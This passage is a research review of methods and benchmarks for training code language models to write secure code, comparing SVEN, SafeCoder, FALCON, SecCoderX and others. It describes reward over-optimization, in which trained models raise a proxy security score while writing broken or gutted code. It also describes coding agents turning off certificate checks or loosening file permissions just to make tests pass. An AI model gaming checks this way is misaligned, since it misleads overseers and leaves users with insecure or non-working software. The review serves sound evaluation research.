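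SRCode did not reduce general programming ability on HumanEval Pro or MBPP Pro, two harder versions of the usual benchmarks. On C and C++ tasks, it scored 38.5%, compared with 25.0% for the 14-billion-parameter PurpCode model. That comparison isn't quite fair to PurpCode, because its security reward came from Python detectors. On Python tasks, SRCode scored 54.2% and PurpCode scored 52.0%.

Quan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of token rewards with a C function that reads an array index from text and must return −1 if the index is invalid. These are simplified versions of the two models' code:

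```c
if (*endptr != '\0' || index < 0 || index >= size)
    exit(EXIT_FAILURE);   // ordinary PPO

if (*endptr != '\0' || index < 0 || index >= size)
    return -1;            // SRCode
```

Both versions prevent an out-of-bounds read, but the first ends the program, so an attacker could shut it down with a bad index. The example doesn't explain much about token rewards, because the security check is the same in both versions. The models differ in whether they follow the instruction about what to return.

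Some of SRCode's gain may also come from its 480-billion-parameter teacher model, which is nearly 70 times the size of the model being trained. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only be as good as the teacher's judgments. They didn't test a version in which the teacher gives the whole program a single score, which would have separated the benefit of a strong teacher from that of token rewards.

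### Scoring code as the model writes it

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that can judge unfinished code. It is a *process reward model*, which scores each step of an answer as well as the finished result. A step is roughly a block of code between blank lines.

The labels come from pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. A block in the vulnerable version counts as vulnerable if the fix changed it, and every block in the fixed version counts as secure. This labeling has the same problem as other commit data, because a block that the programmer only tidied also counts as vulnerable.

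At each step, the model's score is the probability that the code is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable. The total for a program gives more weight to low scores:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

The parameter τ controls how strongly the worst steps dominate the total. With τ = 1 and step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8, the total is −0.35, compared with a plain average of 0.33. This weighting suits security because one bad block can make an otherwise careful program exploitable.

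Yu and colleagues left two common datasets out of their training data after finding that the vulnerable programs in them were much longer than the secure ones. In BigVul, one of the two, vulnerable programs averaged 720 tokens and secure programs 256. A detector could do well on this data just by measuring length, and a code model trained with that detector might then learn to write short programs.

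SecCodePRM's results vary suspiciously between test sets. It classified 96.8% of programs correctly on paired PrimeVul data but only 72% on SVEN's hand-picked pairs. It never flagged a fixed PrimeVul program, while SecCoderX's detector was close to chance on PrimeVul. SecCodePRM may have learned surface features of PrimeVul's examples that don't apply to other code. On unfinished SVEN programs, fewer than half of the blocks it flagged were vulnerable.

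Even an unreliable detector can be useful for choosing between programs. In one experiment, a code model wrote 20 candidates for each CWEval task, and a scorer selected one. These are the joint rates:

| Code model | Ranked by the model's own probability | General process reward model | SecCodePRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.7% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 41.6% | 47.9% | 54.6% |

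SecCodePRM did best, and the programs it chose also worked more often. But a reward model with no security training achieved about half the improvement, so part of the benefit comes from choosing better code in general.

Yu and colleagues suggest using the detector as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they tested it only for ranking, where its errors do much less harm. If the detector wrongly labels some kind of vulnerable program as secure, ranking can choose such a program only if it is among the 20 candidates, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model generate more of them with every update.

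### Attacking the program instead

FALCON (Le et al., October 2026) judges a program by what it does when it runs. An attacker model writes short scripts, called probes, that call the program with hostile inputs and record what happens. A separate verifier judges the recording without an expected result from the attacker.

For the mailing-list page, a probe might submit `x' OR '1'='1` as the email address. FALCON records the command that reaches the database. If the hostile text is part of the SQL command, a fixed rule reports a violation. In the repaired version, the text arrives separately as a parameter, so the rule reports no violation. FALCON checks only the result, so this works even if the code built the query in a helper function that an analyzer couldn't follow.

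A probe can also produce false evidence. It might replace the function it is supposed to attack, or read a secret file itself and then report that the program leaked it. FALCON rejects probes that do this and requires evidence that the program under test caused the recorded event.

The verifier first checks whether the program crashed from a memory error. It then applies 21 fixed rules, which cover 33 CWEs. One rule checks for a marked file that the probe placed outside the permitted directory, and another checks whether a protected record reached a user who shouldn't see it. Le and colleagues wrote the rules from MITRE's descriptions of each weakness and did not adjust them to benchmark results. When FALCON helps a model repair code, a language model judges any recording that the crash check and rules can't decide.

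For reinforcement learning, FALCON leaves out the language model. A program loses its security reward only if the crash check or a fixed rule confirms a violation. Every other program gets the full reward, including those for which no valid probe ran. This limits false alarms, but any flaw the probes don't trigger goes unpenalized.

Judging a recording is easier than judging source code. On CWEval, GPT-5.2 was right 88.0% of the time when it read recordings and 61.2% when it read code. The crash check and fixed rules were right 97.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.3% of secure cases. But these tests used CWEval's own attack inputs, so they measure how well FALCON recognizes a successful attack, not how often it finds one.

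Finding an attack is the harder part. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own CWEval programs, FALCON reported violations in 20% of tasks with one probe per program and 40% with 10 to 20 probes. GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker attacker, reached only 17% with 10 to 20 probes. A program that survives a few probes may therefore still be vulnerable.

### Reported and real progress

Before training any models, Le and colleagues tested whether different kinds of feedback could help GPT-5.4-mini fix its own code. The model wrote solutions to the CWEval tasks and then revised them using feedback from FALCON, CodeQL, a language model that judged the source code, or an attacker that wrote complete security tests with expected results. They compared how much progress each source of feedback reported with the change in the joint rate on CWEval's hidden tests. These are the changes between the first and fifth rounds:

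| Feedback | Reported increase in secure programs | Change in joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language-model judge | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| Attacker's own tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

Based on the figures for each language, the model appears to have solved six more Python tasks with the judge's feedback, but four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go. The judge approved more programs overall, so it apparently couldn't distinguish the improvements from the regressions.

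CodeQL's few findings were more useful than the many warnings from a language model reading source code, although its overall accuracy on CWEval was no better. The kinds of errors they make may explain this. CodeQL's errors are mostly missed flaws, while the three language models tested as source-code judges also flagged between 37% and 51% of secure cases. A missed flaw leaves the program unchanged, but a false alarm makes the model change safe code, possibly breaking it. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

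FALCON doesn't rely on the attacker for a test's expected output, because if that output were wrong, the model would have to break a correct program to pass the test.

### Six rewards compared

Le and colleagues then used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on REAL's 655 SecCodePLT+ tasks. Half of each reward was the share of unit tests passed, and the other half came from REAL's analyzer, SecCodePRM, FALCON or the average of two of them. They ran each version with three random seeds. The scores below are joint rates on 164 other tasks, and no reward included the security tests used to compute them.

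| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The paper's text doesn't specify which score belongs to which of the two combinations with FALCON. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the scores appear in the same order as the rewards.

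All six rewards rose steadily during training, so a researcher could not have told from the training curves that some models were doing much worse. When either REAL's analyzer or SecCodePRM supplied the reward, the 3B model's joint rate eventually fell while the reward kept rising. This is *reward over-optimization*, in which a model past some point gets better at earning the proxy reward and worse at the task the reward was meant to represent.

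A small difference in unit-test results would be enough to cause it. Suppose secure solutions to a task pass 90% of the unit tests on average, and vulnerable solutions that the analyzer misses pass 95%. Both get the full security reward, so their total rewards are 0.95 and 0.975. Once the model has stopped writing programs that the analyzer flags, it can still increase its reward by replacing secure programs with vulnerable ones. Le and colleagues didn't examine whether this happened, but it would fit REAL's earlier finding that training on functional tests alone made SQL code much less secure.

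Averaging the imperfect rewards from REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM didn't fix the problem. Both judge code without running it, so they may miss some of the same flaws. Even if only one misses a flaw, the code still gets half the security reward. Earlier work on other tasks reduced over-optimization by combining several reward models more cautiously, for example by using the lowest score, but this experiment didn't include that.

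Adding either one to FALCON did help, plausibly because the rewards err in different ways. FALCON rarely penalizes secure code but misses flaws that its probes don't reach. The other two are noisier but can penalize some of those flaws even when no attack succeeds.

The size of FALCON's lead needs some caution because the comparison comes from the FALCON paper itself. The setup was based on REAL's code and tasks, which should have given REAL a fair chance, but SecCodePRM had previously been tested only for ranking. The final security tests run the program, which is a reasonable way to measure security. But this resembles FALCON's method more than the other two, so it may favour FALCON for flaws that are easy to trigger. The comparison didn't include SecCoderX's detector or SRCode's token rewards.

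FALCON's training reward was also weaker than the full system. Generating new attacks for every rollout would have taken a lot of compute, so Qwen3-8B wrote one set of attacks per task, based on the original model's solutions, and training reused that set throughout. A model could learn to withstand those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. Le and colleagues raise this risk and suggest generating new attacks during training, but they haven't tested it.

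## Whether the code still works: independent tests

Le and colleagues compared their six rewards by joint rate, but SVEN, SafeCoder and ProSec measured security on one set of tasks and working code on another. Several groups have since re-tested these methods on tasks that check both. The gains are usually much smaller than in the original papers, and in many cases the model writes code that is both secure and working less often with security training than without it.

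### What separate benchmarks miss

Suppose a model solves half of HumanEval's problems and half of a set of security-related tasks. After security training, its HumanEval score is unchanged, but on every security-related task it writes an unfinished program that compiles and does nothing. Its security rate rises to 100%, while its joint rate, the share of those tasks for which the code is both secure and correct, is zero. A paper that reported only the HumanEval score and the security rate would make the training look completely successful.

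This can happen because HumanEval's short functions give a model few chances to write a vulnerability. Training can change how a model writes code that handles a database or a file path without changing how it sorts a list. Code that does less is also often safer. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program that returns a constant or omits the requested operation may never reach the place where hostile input could do harm.

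He and Vechev reworded some of their security prompts to keep models on the requested task. That probably helped, but they didn't run the resulting programs to see whether they worked.

The SecCoderX paper reports tests of ProSec on CodeLlama-7B. Pass@1 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, was 26.0% both with and without ProSec. But on CWEval's security-related tasks, the share of unit tests passed fell from 42.5% to 27.4% with ProSec.

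### CodeGuard+ and the unfinished query

Fu and colleagues published the first of these re-tests in 2024, along with CodeGuard+. They ran CodeGen-2.7B with and without SVEN's secure prefix on all 91 prompts, and counted a program as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second analyzer, Sonar, flagged it. They also compared ordinary sampling, which draws one token at a time from the most likely candidates, with beam sampling, which keeps several partial programs and extends the promising ones.

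| Model | Sampling | pass@1 | Security rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | Ordinary | 49.9% | 53.7% | 26.1% |
| CodeGen with SVEN | Ordinary | 43.0% | 71.9% | 29.1% |
| CodeGen | Beam | 61.4% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen with SVEN | Beam | 55.2% | 67.4% | 36.3% |

With ordinary sampling, SVEN raised the security rate by 18 points and the joint rate by 3. The secure share of the programs that passed their tests rose from about 52% to 68%, but fewer programs passed. Switching the original model to beam sampling, without any training, raised the joint rate by more than SVEN did.

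Some prompts also had large losses that the average does not show. Of the 33 prompts about weaknesses that SVEN had trained on, 11 had a lower joint rate with the prefix even though the security rate was the same or higher. One of these prompts asks for a web page that greets a visitor by name, which invites cross-site scripting. On this prompt, SVEN raised the security rate from the original model's 22.8% to 100% but lowered the joint rate from 18% to 4%.

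Fu and colleagues don't explain what went wrong on that prompt, but they do show a failure from the mailing-list task, where the joint rate fell by 74 points. SVEN's version ends like this:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))
```

The code passes the address as a separate parameter, so an analyzer has nothing to report. But the query specifies no table and deletes nothing. For another program, which should check whether a website is up, the model wrote only comments.

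He and Vechev had measured a security rate of 100% on their version of this task. SVEN's losses may help explain the failure, because they reward the tokens that changed in a fix but don't measure whether the surrounding query is complete. For SQL injection, those tokens are mainly the placeholder and the separate parameter, so the prefix could push the model towards the placeholder before it has written the rest of the query. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

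The same paper also promotes its own method, *constrained decoding*, which forces chosen safe phrases into the program as the model writes it. With beam sampling, it gave the original CodeGen a joint rate of 51.3%, compared with 36.3% for SVEN. The comparison is uneven because a person has to write the constraints for each prompt, which gives the model a strong hint about the fix. Adding SVEN's prefix to the constraints lowered the joint rate to 46.3%, which is more informative about SVEN.

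### Training that broke secure programs

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested more methods on many more tasks and had no competing method of their own. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec to models that included CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. PromSec leaves the code model unchanged. It repairs code that Bandit has flagged, has a language model write a new prompt from the repaired code, and repeats this until Bandit finds nothing.

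The tasks came from two Python sets. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks with unit tests, and SecCodePLT+ has 1,201 security-related ones, for which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B generated tests from the reference solutions. A program counted as secure if CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyzer, Bearer, all reported no problems.

On BigCodeBench, every method except constrained decoding lowered the joint rate on the open models. Constrained decoding raised it on two models and lowered it on two others, but it had an advantage because its constraints were based on what the analyzers had flagged in the original model's answers. On SecCodePLT+, almost no method raised the joint rate.

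Dai and colleagues then examined programs that were already secure and working. With SVEN, 69% of CodeLlama's programs stayed secure but stopped working, and with SafeCoder 73% did. For Qwen2.5-Coder the figures were 34% and 21%. These programs had no security problem to fix, so the losses reflect damage to the model's programming ability rather than a side effect of repairs. Some of the loss may be ordinary variation between attempts, but that would hardly explain a loss of about 70%.

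They also read the programs that had started out working but insecure and ended up secure but broken, using DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench:

| Method | Programs | Risky code simply removed | Still vulnerable, but analyzers missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% | 3% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% | 25% |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 68% | 3% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% | 0% |

A few of the other programs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. Usually, though, the model left out the risky part of the job, as in CodeGuard+.

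The tasks may be partly at fault. Dai and colleagues describe a flaw that CodeQL missed, in which a function runs a shell script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task requires running that script. If an analyzer flags every program that does what the task requires, a model can pass the analyzer only by leaving out part of the task. On SecCodePLT+, GPT-4o passed all the tests for only 8.7% of tasks. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' difficulty, but tests written from one reference solution may also require details that the prompt doesn't mention.

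The analyzers' results differed so much that the choice of tool could determine whether a method appeared to work. CodeQL passed nearly 100% of programs from both trained and untrained models. For SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeQL passed 98.8% of programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. In a sample of SVEN's output that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, CodeQL found 2 of 21 vulnerable programs, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Two language models used as judges flagged too many safe programs instead. Qwen2.5-72B found 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs but also flagged 18 of the 21 safe ones, and Llama 3.3-70B flagged every program.

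### The January 2026 audit

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues used CodeSecEval to test SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They describe the benchmark as 180 Python tasks, but the SVEN and SafeCoder results come from a completion test that uses 67 of them, with ten programs per task. The unit tests check both function and security, so the pass rate is the share of programs that pass both checks. Percentages are of all expected programs, including those the model failed to produce.

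| Method | No program | Doesn't run properly | Runs but fails the tests | Passes the tests | Cleared by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 20.6% | 46.0% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 66.3% |
| SafeCoder | 26.6% | 37.0% | 33.4% | 3.0% | 64.8% |
| PromSec | 0% | 60.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% |

Their main claim is that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That range comes from dividing the last column by the one before it. This ratio compares a security score with a joint score, so it isn't an error rate for CodeQL. A program that crashes can be free of vulnerabilities, so even a perfect security checker would approve some programs that fail the tests. The figure of 21 is also sensitive to small changes, since SafeCoder's 3.0% is only about 20 programs.

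Tessa and colleagues also state that 37 to 60% of "secure" outputs don't work, but those percentages are shares of all outputs. Among the outputs that CodeQL cleared, the share is higher for SVEN and SafeCoder and about the same for PromSec. CodeQL flagged 13.1% of SVEN's outputs. Even if all of those were broken, another 32.9% of its outputs were broken and cleared, which is at least 49% of everything CodeQL cleared. The same arithmetic gives minimums of 44% for SafeCoder and 59% for PromSec.

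One PromSec example shows how strict the tests are. The task was to write a function that creates a private key. PromSec's program creates a key of a safe size, but it is a script that lacks the function the task named, so the tests had nothing to call. A person could fix this quickly, but a program that depended on the function would fail.

### A rule that every check must agree

Tessa and colleagues' strictest score counted a program as secure and working only if it passed CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. They calculated it for the original prompts and for two kinds of rewording, one that makes the comments more casual and one that contradicts the security advice in the comments.

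| Method | Unit tests: original | Casual | Contradicting | All must agree: original | Casual | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 10.2% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% | 15.2% | 17.6% |

The right half of this table can't be correct as described. A program that passes all four checks has passed the unit tests, so the all-must-agree rate can't exceed the unit-test rate, yet it does in every case. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it is always within 0.1 points of GPT-4o's approval rate. The most likely explanation is that the calculation combined the three checks that don't run the code and left out the unit tests.

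The audit's headline result, a collapse in joint rates to between 3 and 17% under reworded prompts, comes from the right half and overstates the change. The rates started between 7 and 16%, and the contradicting comments raised two of the three. The unit-test results are worse and more consistent, with all six rates falling to between 1.3 and 4.8%.

Even if the calculation were right, the rule would underestimate how often a model succeeds, because each extra check removes some vulnerable programs but also adds its own false alarms. Le and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged 18% of secure cases and that language models reading source code flagged 37 to 51%. If those errors were independent, the two checks together would reject 48 to 60% of secure programs. Requiring every tool to agree makes more sense for someone who wants to be very sure about one program.

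The audit also reports no CodeSecEval scores for the untrained models. Its table can't be used to rank the methods, because SVEN ran on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The only untrained scores are for CodeGen on HumanEval, and they are identical to He and Vechev's. CodeGen is so weak on HumanEval that it would probably have a low joint rate on CodeSecEval whatever prefix it used. The audit is therefore good evidence that these systems rarely write secure, working code on such tasks, but it provides almost no evidence that security training made them worse.

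The rewordings also lowered security under the methods' own test procedures. SVEN's security rate fell from 93.7% by about 9 points with casual comments and 13 with contradicting ones. SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% by 2.7 and 8.4 points. The drop from contradicting comments is hard to interpret, because a model that omits a safety check when instructed to is following the prompt. The drop from casual comments is a clearer sign of weakness, since they contain no unsafe instructions, but it is small for SafeCoder.

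Contradicting comments raised the security rate of SVEN's vulnerable prefix from 35.2% to 46.3%, but made the secure prefix less secure. This suggests that unfamiliar wording weakens both prefixes, so the model behaves more like the original.

### SecCoderX's comparison with its rivals

The developers of SecCoderX, in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, re-ran SafeCoder and ProSec next to their own method and the untrained models. That gives their comparison the baseline the January audit lacks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

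| Training | CyberSecEval: secure | Works | Joint | CWEval: secure | Works | Joint | Average joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 54.3% | 32.0% | 33.6% | 60.2% | 32.9% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 39.4% | 24.3% | 19.5% | 41.3% | 16.0% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 16.1% | 27.4% | 48.6% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 69.4% | 56.5% | 37.3% | 38.7% | 56.1% | 34.3% | 35.8% |

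SafeCoder and ProSec cut the model's joint rate by more than a third. They also lowered the rate for the other two models. CodeLlama-7B fell from 20.0% to 17.2% with SafeCoder and to 11.6% with ProSec, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 28.4% to 19.5% with SafeCoder and to 13.1% with ProSec.

The developers have a stake in this result, and some of their choices favour SecCoderX. On CyberSecEval, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade how well each program did its job. They argue that these grades are reliable because they put the models in nearly the same order as CWEval's unit tests. That isn't true for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where Gemini ranked SecCoderX above the untrained model and SafeCoder above ProSec, but the unit tests ranked both pairs the other way.

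On CWEval alone, where tests run the code, SecCoderX gained 1.4 points on this model, which is fewer than two of the 119 tasks, with one program per task. It gained 3.9 points on the smaller Qwen model and lost 0.9 on CodeLlama. The claim that SecCoderX avoids the damage done by earlier methods is much better supported than the claim that it improves the joint rate by about 10%. The 10% is a relative figure and depends heavily on Gemini's grades.

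The competing methods were also probably not used as their designers intended. SafeCoder is meant to be applied during instruction tuning, but all three models in this comparison had already been instruction-tuned. Retraining such a model on SafeCoder's mixture, which includes an older set of general coding tasks, could easily undo the better tuning it already had. Consistent with this explanation, SafeCoder raised CodeLlama's pass@1 on HumanEval+ from 26.0% to 34.9% but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 79.9% to 62.1%.

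ProSec is supposed to use a model's own mistakes. No ProSec data was available for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so SecCoderX used the data ProSec had made from CodeLlama's mistakes. This may have hurt ProSec's result on the Qwen model, but it can't explain the result on CodeLlama, where the joint rate fell by more than 40% of its original value.

### The October 2026 re-evaluation

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for making generated code more secure, efficient or maintainable. Only 70 measured any of these qualities besides the one they were trying to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported gains came with no information on whether the code still worked.

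Kadam then ran 66 of the methods on one current model, Gemma 4 31B, and compared them with *best-of-n sampling*, a baseline that most of the original papers lack. In this baseline, the untrained model writes several programs and a ranker picks one, based largely on an analyzer's findings. Kadam gave each method and the baseline the same number of calls to the model.

Of the 66 methods, 51 scored higher on average than a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the statistical margin of error, and 22 were worse. One in 66 is about what chance would produce. Security methods also reduced analyzer findings far more often than they raised the share of code that was both secure and working. These totals cover prompting, feedback loops and other approaches as well as training, and methods for speed and readability as well as security, so they don't show how well SafeCoder or ProSec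 in particular works.

Best-of-n is a hard baseline for a trained model to beat because it uses several calls for every answer. Training costs money once, and its benefit then applies to the first attempt. A company that answers millions of requests might prefer a modest gain from training to a larger gain from best-of-n that multiplies its running costs.

Kadam also gives a reason to doubt some of the reported damage to working code. On the two models that did best on a single attempt, almost every method lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by nearly 10 points. But on problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no method changed correctness by more than the margin of error. HumanEval's problems have been public since 2021, and strong models may have partly memorized the answers. Any change to how such a model writes code could lower its score by disrupting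 its recall of those answers, without making it worse at programming.

SafeCoder's 18-point drop on HumanEval+ with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B may therefore overstate the harm. But the same model's functional score on CWEval also fell, by 19 points. CWEval came out in 2025, after Qwen2.5-Coder, so that drop is unlikely to come from the model forgetting memorized answers.

### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest contradiction concerns SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* reports a large gain in its joint rate, and the SecCoderX developers report a large loss:

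| Tasks | How security was checked | Untrained | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CodeGuard+ tasks | CodeQL | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| CyberSecEval | Pattern-based detector | 32.0% | 24.3% |
| CWEval | Tests that run the code | 32.9% | 16.0% |

Part of the difference comes from how security is checked. In the SecCoderX paper's results, training with SafeCoder raised a model's security score by 6 points on CyberSecEval but lowered the same model's score by 14 on CWEval. CyberSecEval's detector clears a program that does nothing, whereas CWEval's security tests run the program and check for a safe result, which a broken program may not produce. Before training, nearly all the model's answers that counted as secure on CWEval also worked.

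The CodeGuard+ tasks were also easier. The untrained model solved 81% of them but passed only 60% of CWEval's unit tests. There are so few CodeGuard+ tasks that a handful of short, standard fixes could produce most of the gain. If the task-vector experiments started from a model without instruction tuning, they also used SafeCoder closer to the way its designers intended.

"Joint rate" also has several definitions. If a secure program passes half of its unit tests, CodeGuard+ gives it 0 and the SecCoderX developers give it 0.5. Dai and colleagues propose a score called SAFE, which multiplies security by a curve that favours nearly complete programs:

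$$\text{SAFE} = \text{secure} \times \frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1}$$

Here *p* is the share of unit tests passed, so this program would score 0.38. With CodeLlama on SecCodePLT+, constrained decoding scored higher than PromSec under the strict definition but lower under SAFE, for the same programs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* uses the strict score as its main result because partly working code isn't ready to use, and it uses SAFE to show partial progress.

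According to *SEEK*, several later studies have adopted CodeGuard+'s definitions. This makes their numbers easier to compare, but only where the studies also use the same security checks.

Differences between base models explain much of the rest. The low rates in the January audit come from models released in 2022 and 2023, whereas SVEN's prefix raised the joint rate on most newer models in the task-vector experiments. SafeCoder's general training data improved CodeLlama's programming but worsened Qwen2.5-Coder's. Data that is better than what a 2023 model learned from can still make a later model worse at programming.

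Some differences do seem to come from the methods. The SecCoderX paper compared three methods using the same models, tasks and scoring. On CyberSecEval, ProSec lost more functionality than SafeCoder on all three models, and SecCoderX lost little or none. SecCoderX's reward penalizes programs that shrink too much, and the other two methods have no such penalty. Dai and colleagues also read the broken programs from the four methods they tested, and missing code was the most common failure for each.

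## Unseen weaknesses and work in whole repositories

Most tests so far have used single-file tasks with the same kinds of weakness as the training data. Real projects have weaknesses that no training set covers, and coding agents now edit projects with hundreds of files. The gains from training should carry over to unseen weaknesses and large projects if the model has learned to write careful code in general, but they should shrink as tasks get further from the training examples if it has only learned a list of fixes.

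### SVEN outside its nine weaknesses

He and Vechev tested SVEN on two sets of scenarios for CWEs that were missing from its training data. These are the security rates for CodeGen-2.7B:

| Test scenarios | No prefix | Secure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 9 trained CWEs (18 scenarios) | 59.1% | 92.3% |
| 4 unseen CWEs (12 scenarios) | 53.4% | 77.1% |
| 13 unseen CWEs (17 scenarios) | 49.1% | 57.3% |

The gain falls from 33 points to 24 and then to 8. The middle row overstates how far the prefix generalizes, because one of its four CWEs is CWE-119, the general category for buffer errors, which includes the out-of-bounds reads and writes that SVEN was trained on. In the CWE-119 scenario with the clearest improvement, the model has to index a fixed array, much like in one of the trained scenarios.

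Loading YAML files is a better example of generalization. The prefix made the model more likely to write `yaml.safe_load`, which never appears in the training data. He and Vechev think this is because the data contains other functions whose names start with `safe_`. If so, the model learned something broader than a single fix, but what it learned depends on how programmers name their functions.

That wouldn't help when the safe choice is a number. In one scenario, the model must choose permissions that restrict access to a saved file (CWE-732), and the prefix lowered the security rate there by 19.9 points. He and Vechev say the prefix doesn't make code less secure on the weaknesses where it fails to generalize, which is true on average but not in this scenario.

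### Held-out tests of later methods

SafeCoder's results on unseen weaknesses were also uneven, with a gain for one model and a loss for another. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* compared several methods on CWEs missing from SecVecCoder's training data. SecVecCoder had the highest joint rate on three of six models. But SafeCoder beat it by 19.3 to 29.6 points on the two StarCoder2 models, probably because SafeCoder's training data included those CWEs. The large gap suggests that training on examples of the specific weakness still matters a great deal.

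*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) claims that its training method, Tree-like Self-Play, generalizes to unseen CWEs. The researchers trained models on C and C++ code covering 110 CWEs and tested them on the 40 in CodeQL's standard benchmark. They don't establish that the 40 were absent from the 110, so this isn't clearly a test of unseen weaknesses. More usefully, they found that ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of vulnerabilities in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's output, from 30 to 58, while self-play reduced it to 26.

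The best evidence for a general habit comes from SecPI, whose training problems are all in Python. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the joint rate on CWEval's tasks in other languages rose by 14.0 points for QwQ 32B and by 4.5 to 6.1 points for the three distilled models. Depending on the model, these gains ranged from about half the size of the gain on the whole benchmark to the same size. After training, nearly all of QwQ's reasoning mentioned security, and the share that included terms related to the relevant CWE rose by 37 to 48 points.

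SecPI's transfer between injection flaws and memory safety is weaker evidence because the teacher's reasoning also mentions CWEs that it rules out. In one published example, it accepts CWE-20 and rules out CWE-130, which concerns inconsistent length values. Training on injection problems can therefore include text about memory safety even when no program in the training data has a memory flaw.

### Flaws that depend on other files

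Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks in real repositories. The tasks cover about 77 CWEs (counts range from 76 to 79 across papers). The repositories average 236,000 lines of code. The reference solutions change an average of 175 lines in 1.8 files, compared with about ten lines for a CWEval task.

Zhao and colleagues started with commits that fixed a vulnerability and also changed the project's tests. For each commit, one coding agent deleted the affected feature from the vulnerable version, and another wrote a request describing what the feature should do without mentioning the vulnerability. The existing tests check whether the new code works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it is secure. The original vulnerable version has to pass the existing tests and fail the security tests, while the fixed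 version has to pass both. People also reviewed the security tests and revised those that would have rejected a safe solution just because it differed from the original.

One task involves a password-checking function in Django, a Python web framework. The function must return false if an account has no usable password. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that does so immediately. Elsewhere in Django, a login attempt with an unknown username takes about as long as a real password check. Accounts with no usable password therefore get a noticeably faster response, so an attacker can time login attempts to find out which of these usernames exist. The function returns the right result, and the flaw is only apparent to someone who knows how the rest of the login code behaves.

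In Le and colleagues' experiments on SusVibes, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, met the benchmark's functional criterion on 93.0% of tasks but met the security criterion, which also requires the code to work, on only 28.5%. Both criteria allow some test failures where the task's baseline has them. The agent software also made a large difference, as the same model's functional score was 54.3% in SWE-agent and 59.1% in Claude Code.

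### Settings and commands

An agent can also make a project insecure without writing a vulnerable function. A program that downloads data over an encrypted connection should check the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server and not an impostor. If a test server's certificate is out of date, the download fails, and the quickest fix is to turn the check off. Similarly, if a program can't write to a directory, the quickest fix is to let every user on the machine write to it. Both changes make functional tests pass.

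Whether an analyzer can detect such a change depends largely on where the agent made it:

| Where the change is | Example | What could flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | `requests.get(url, verify=False)` or `os.chmod(path, 0o777)` | Bandit and CodeQL have rules for both |
| Configuration file | `verify_tls: false` | Semgrep, if someone has written a rule for that setting |
| Setup script | `curl -k https://...` | Semgrep, with a suitable rule |
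| Command the agent runs | `chmod -R 777 uploads` | A check of the agent's command log |

The Python code in the second row might be `requests.get(url, verify=settings["verify_tls"])`. Whether that line is safe depends on the configuration file, which Bandit doesn't read. A command from the last row may leave no trace in the code the agent submits, so a scan of the repository would miss it.

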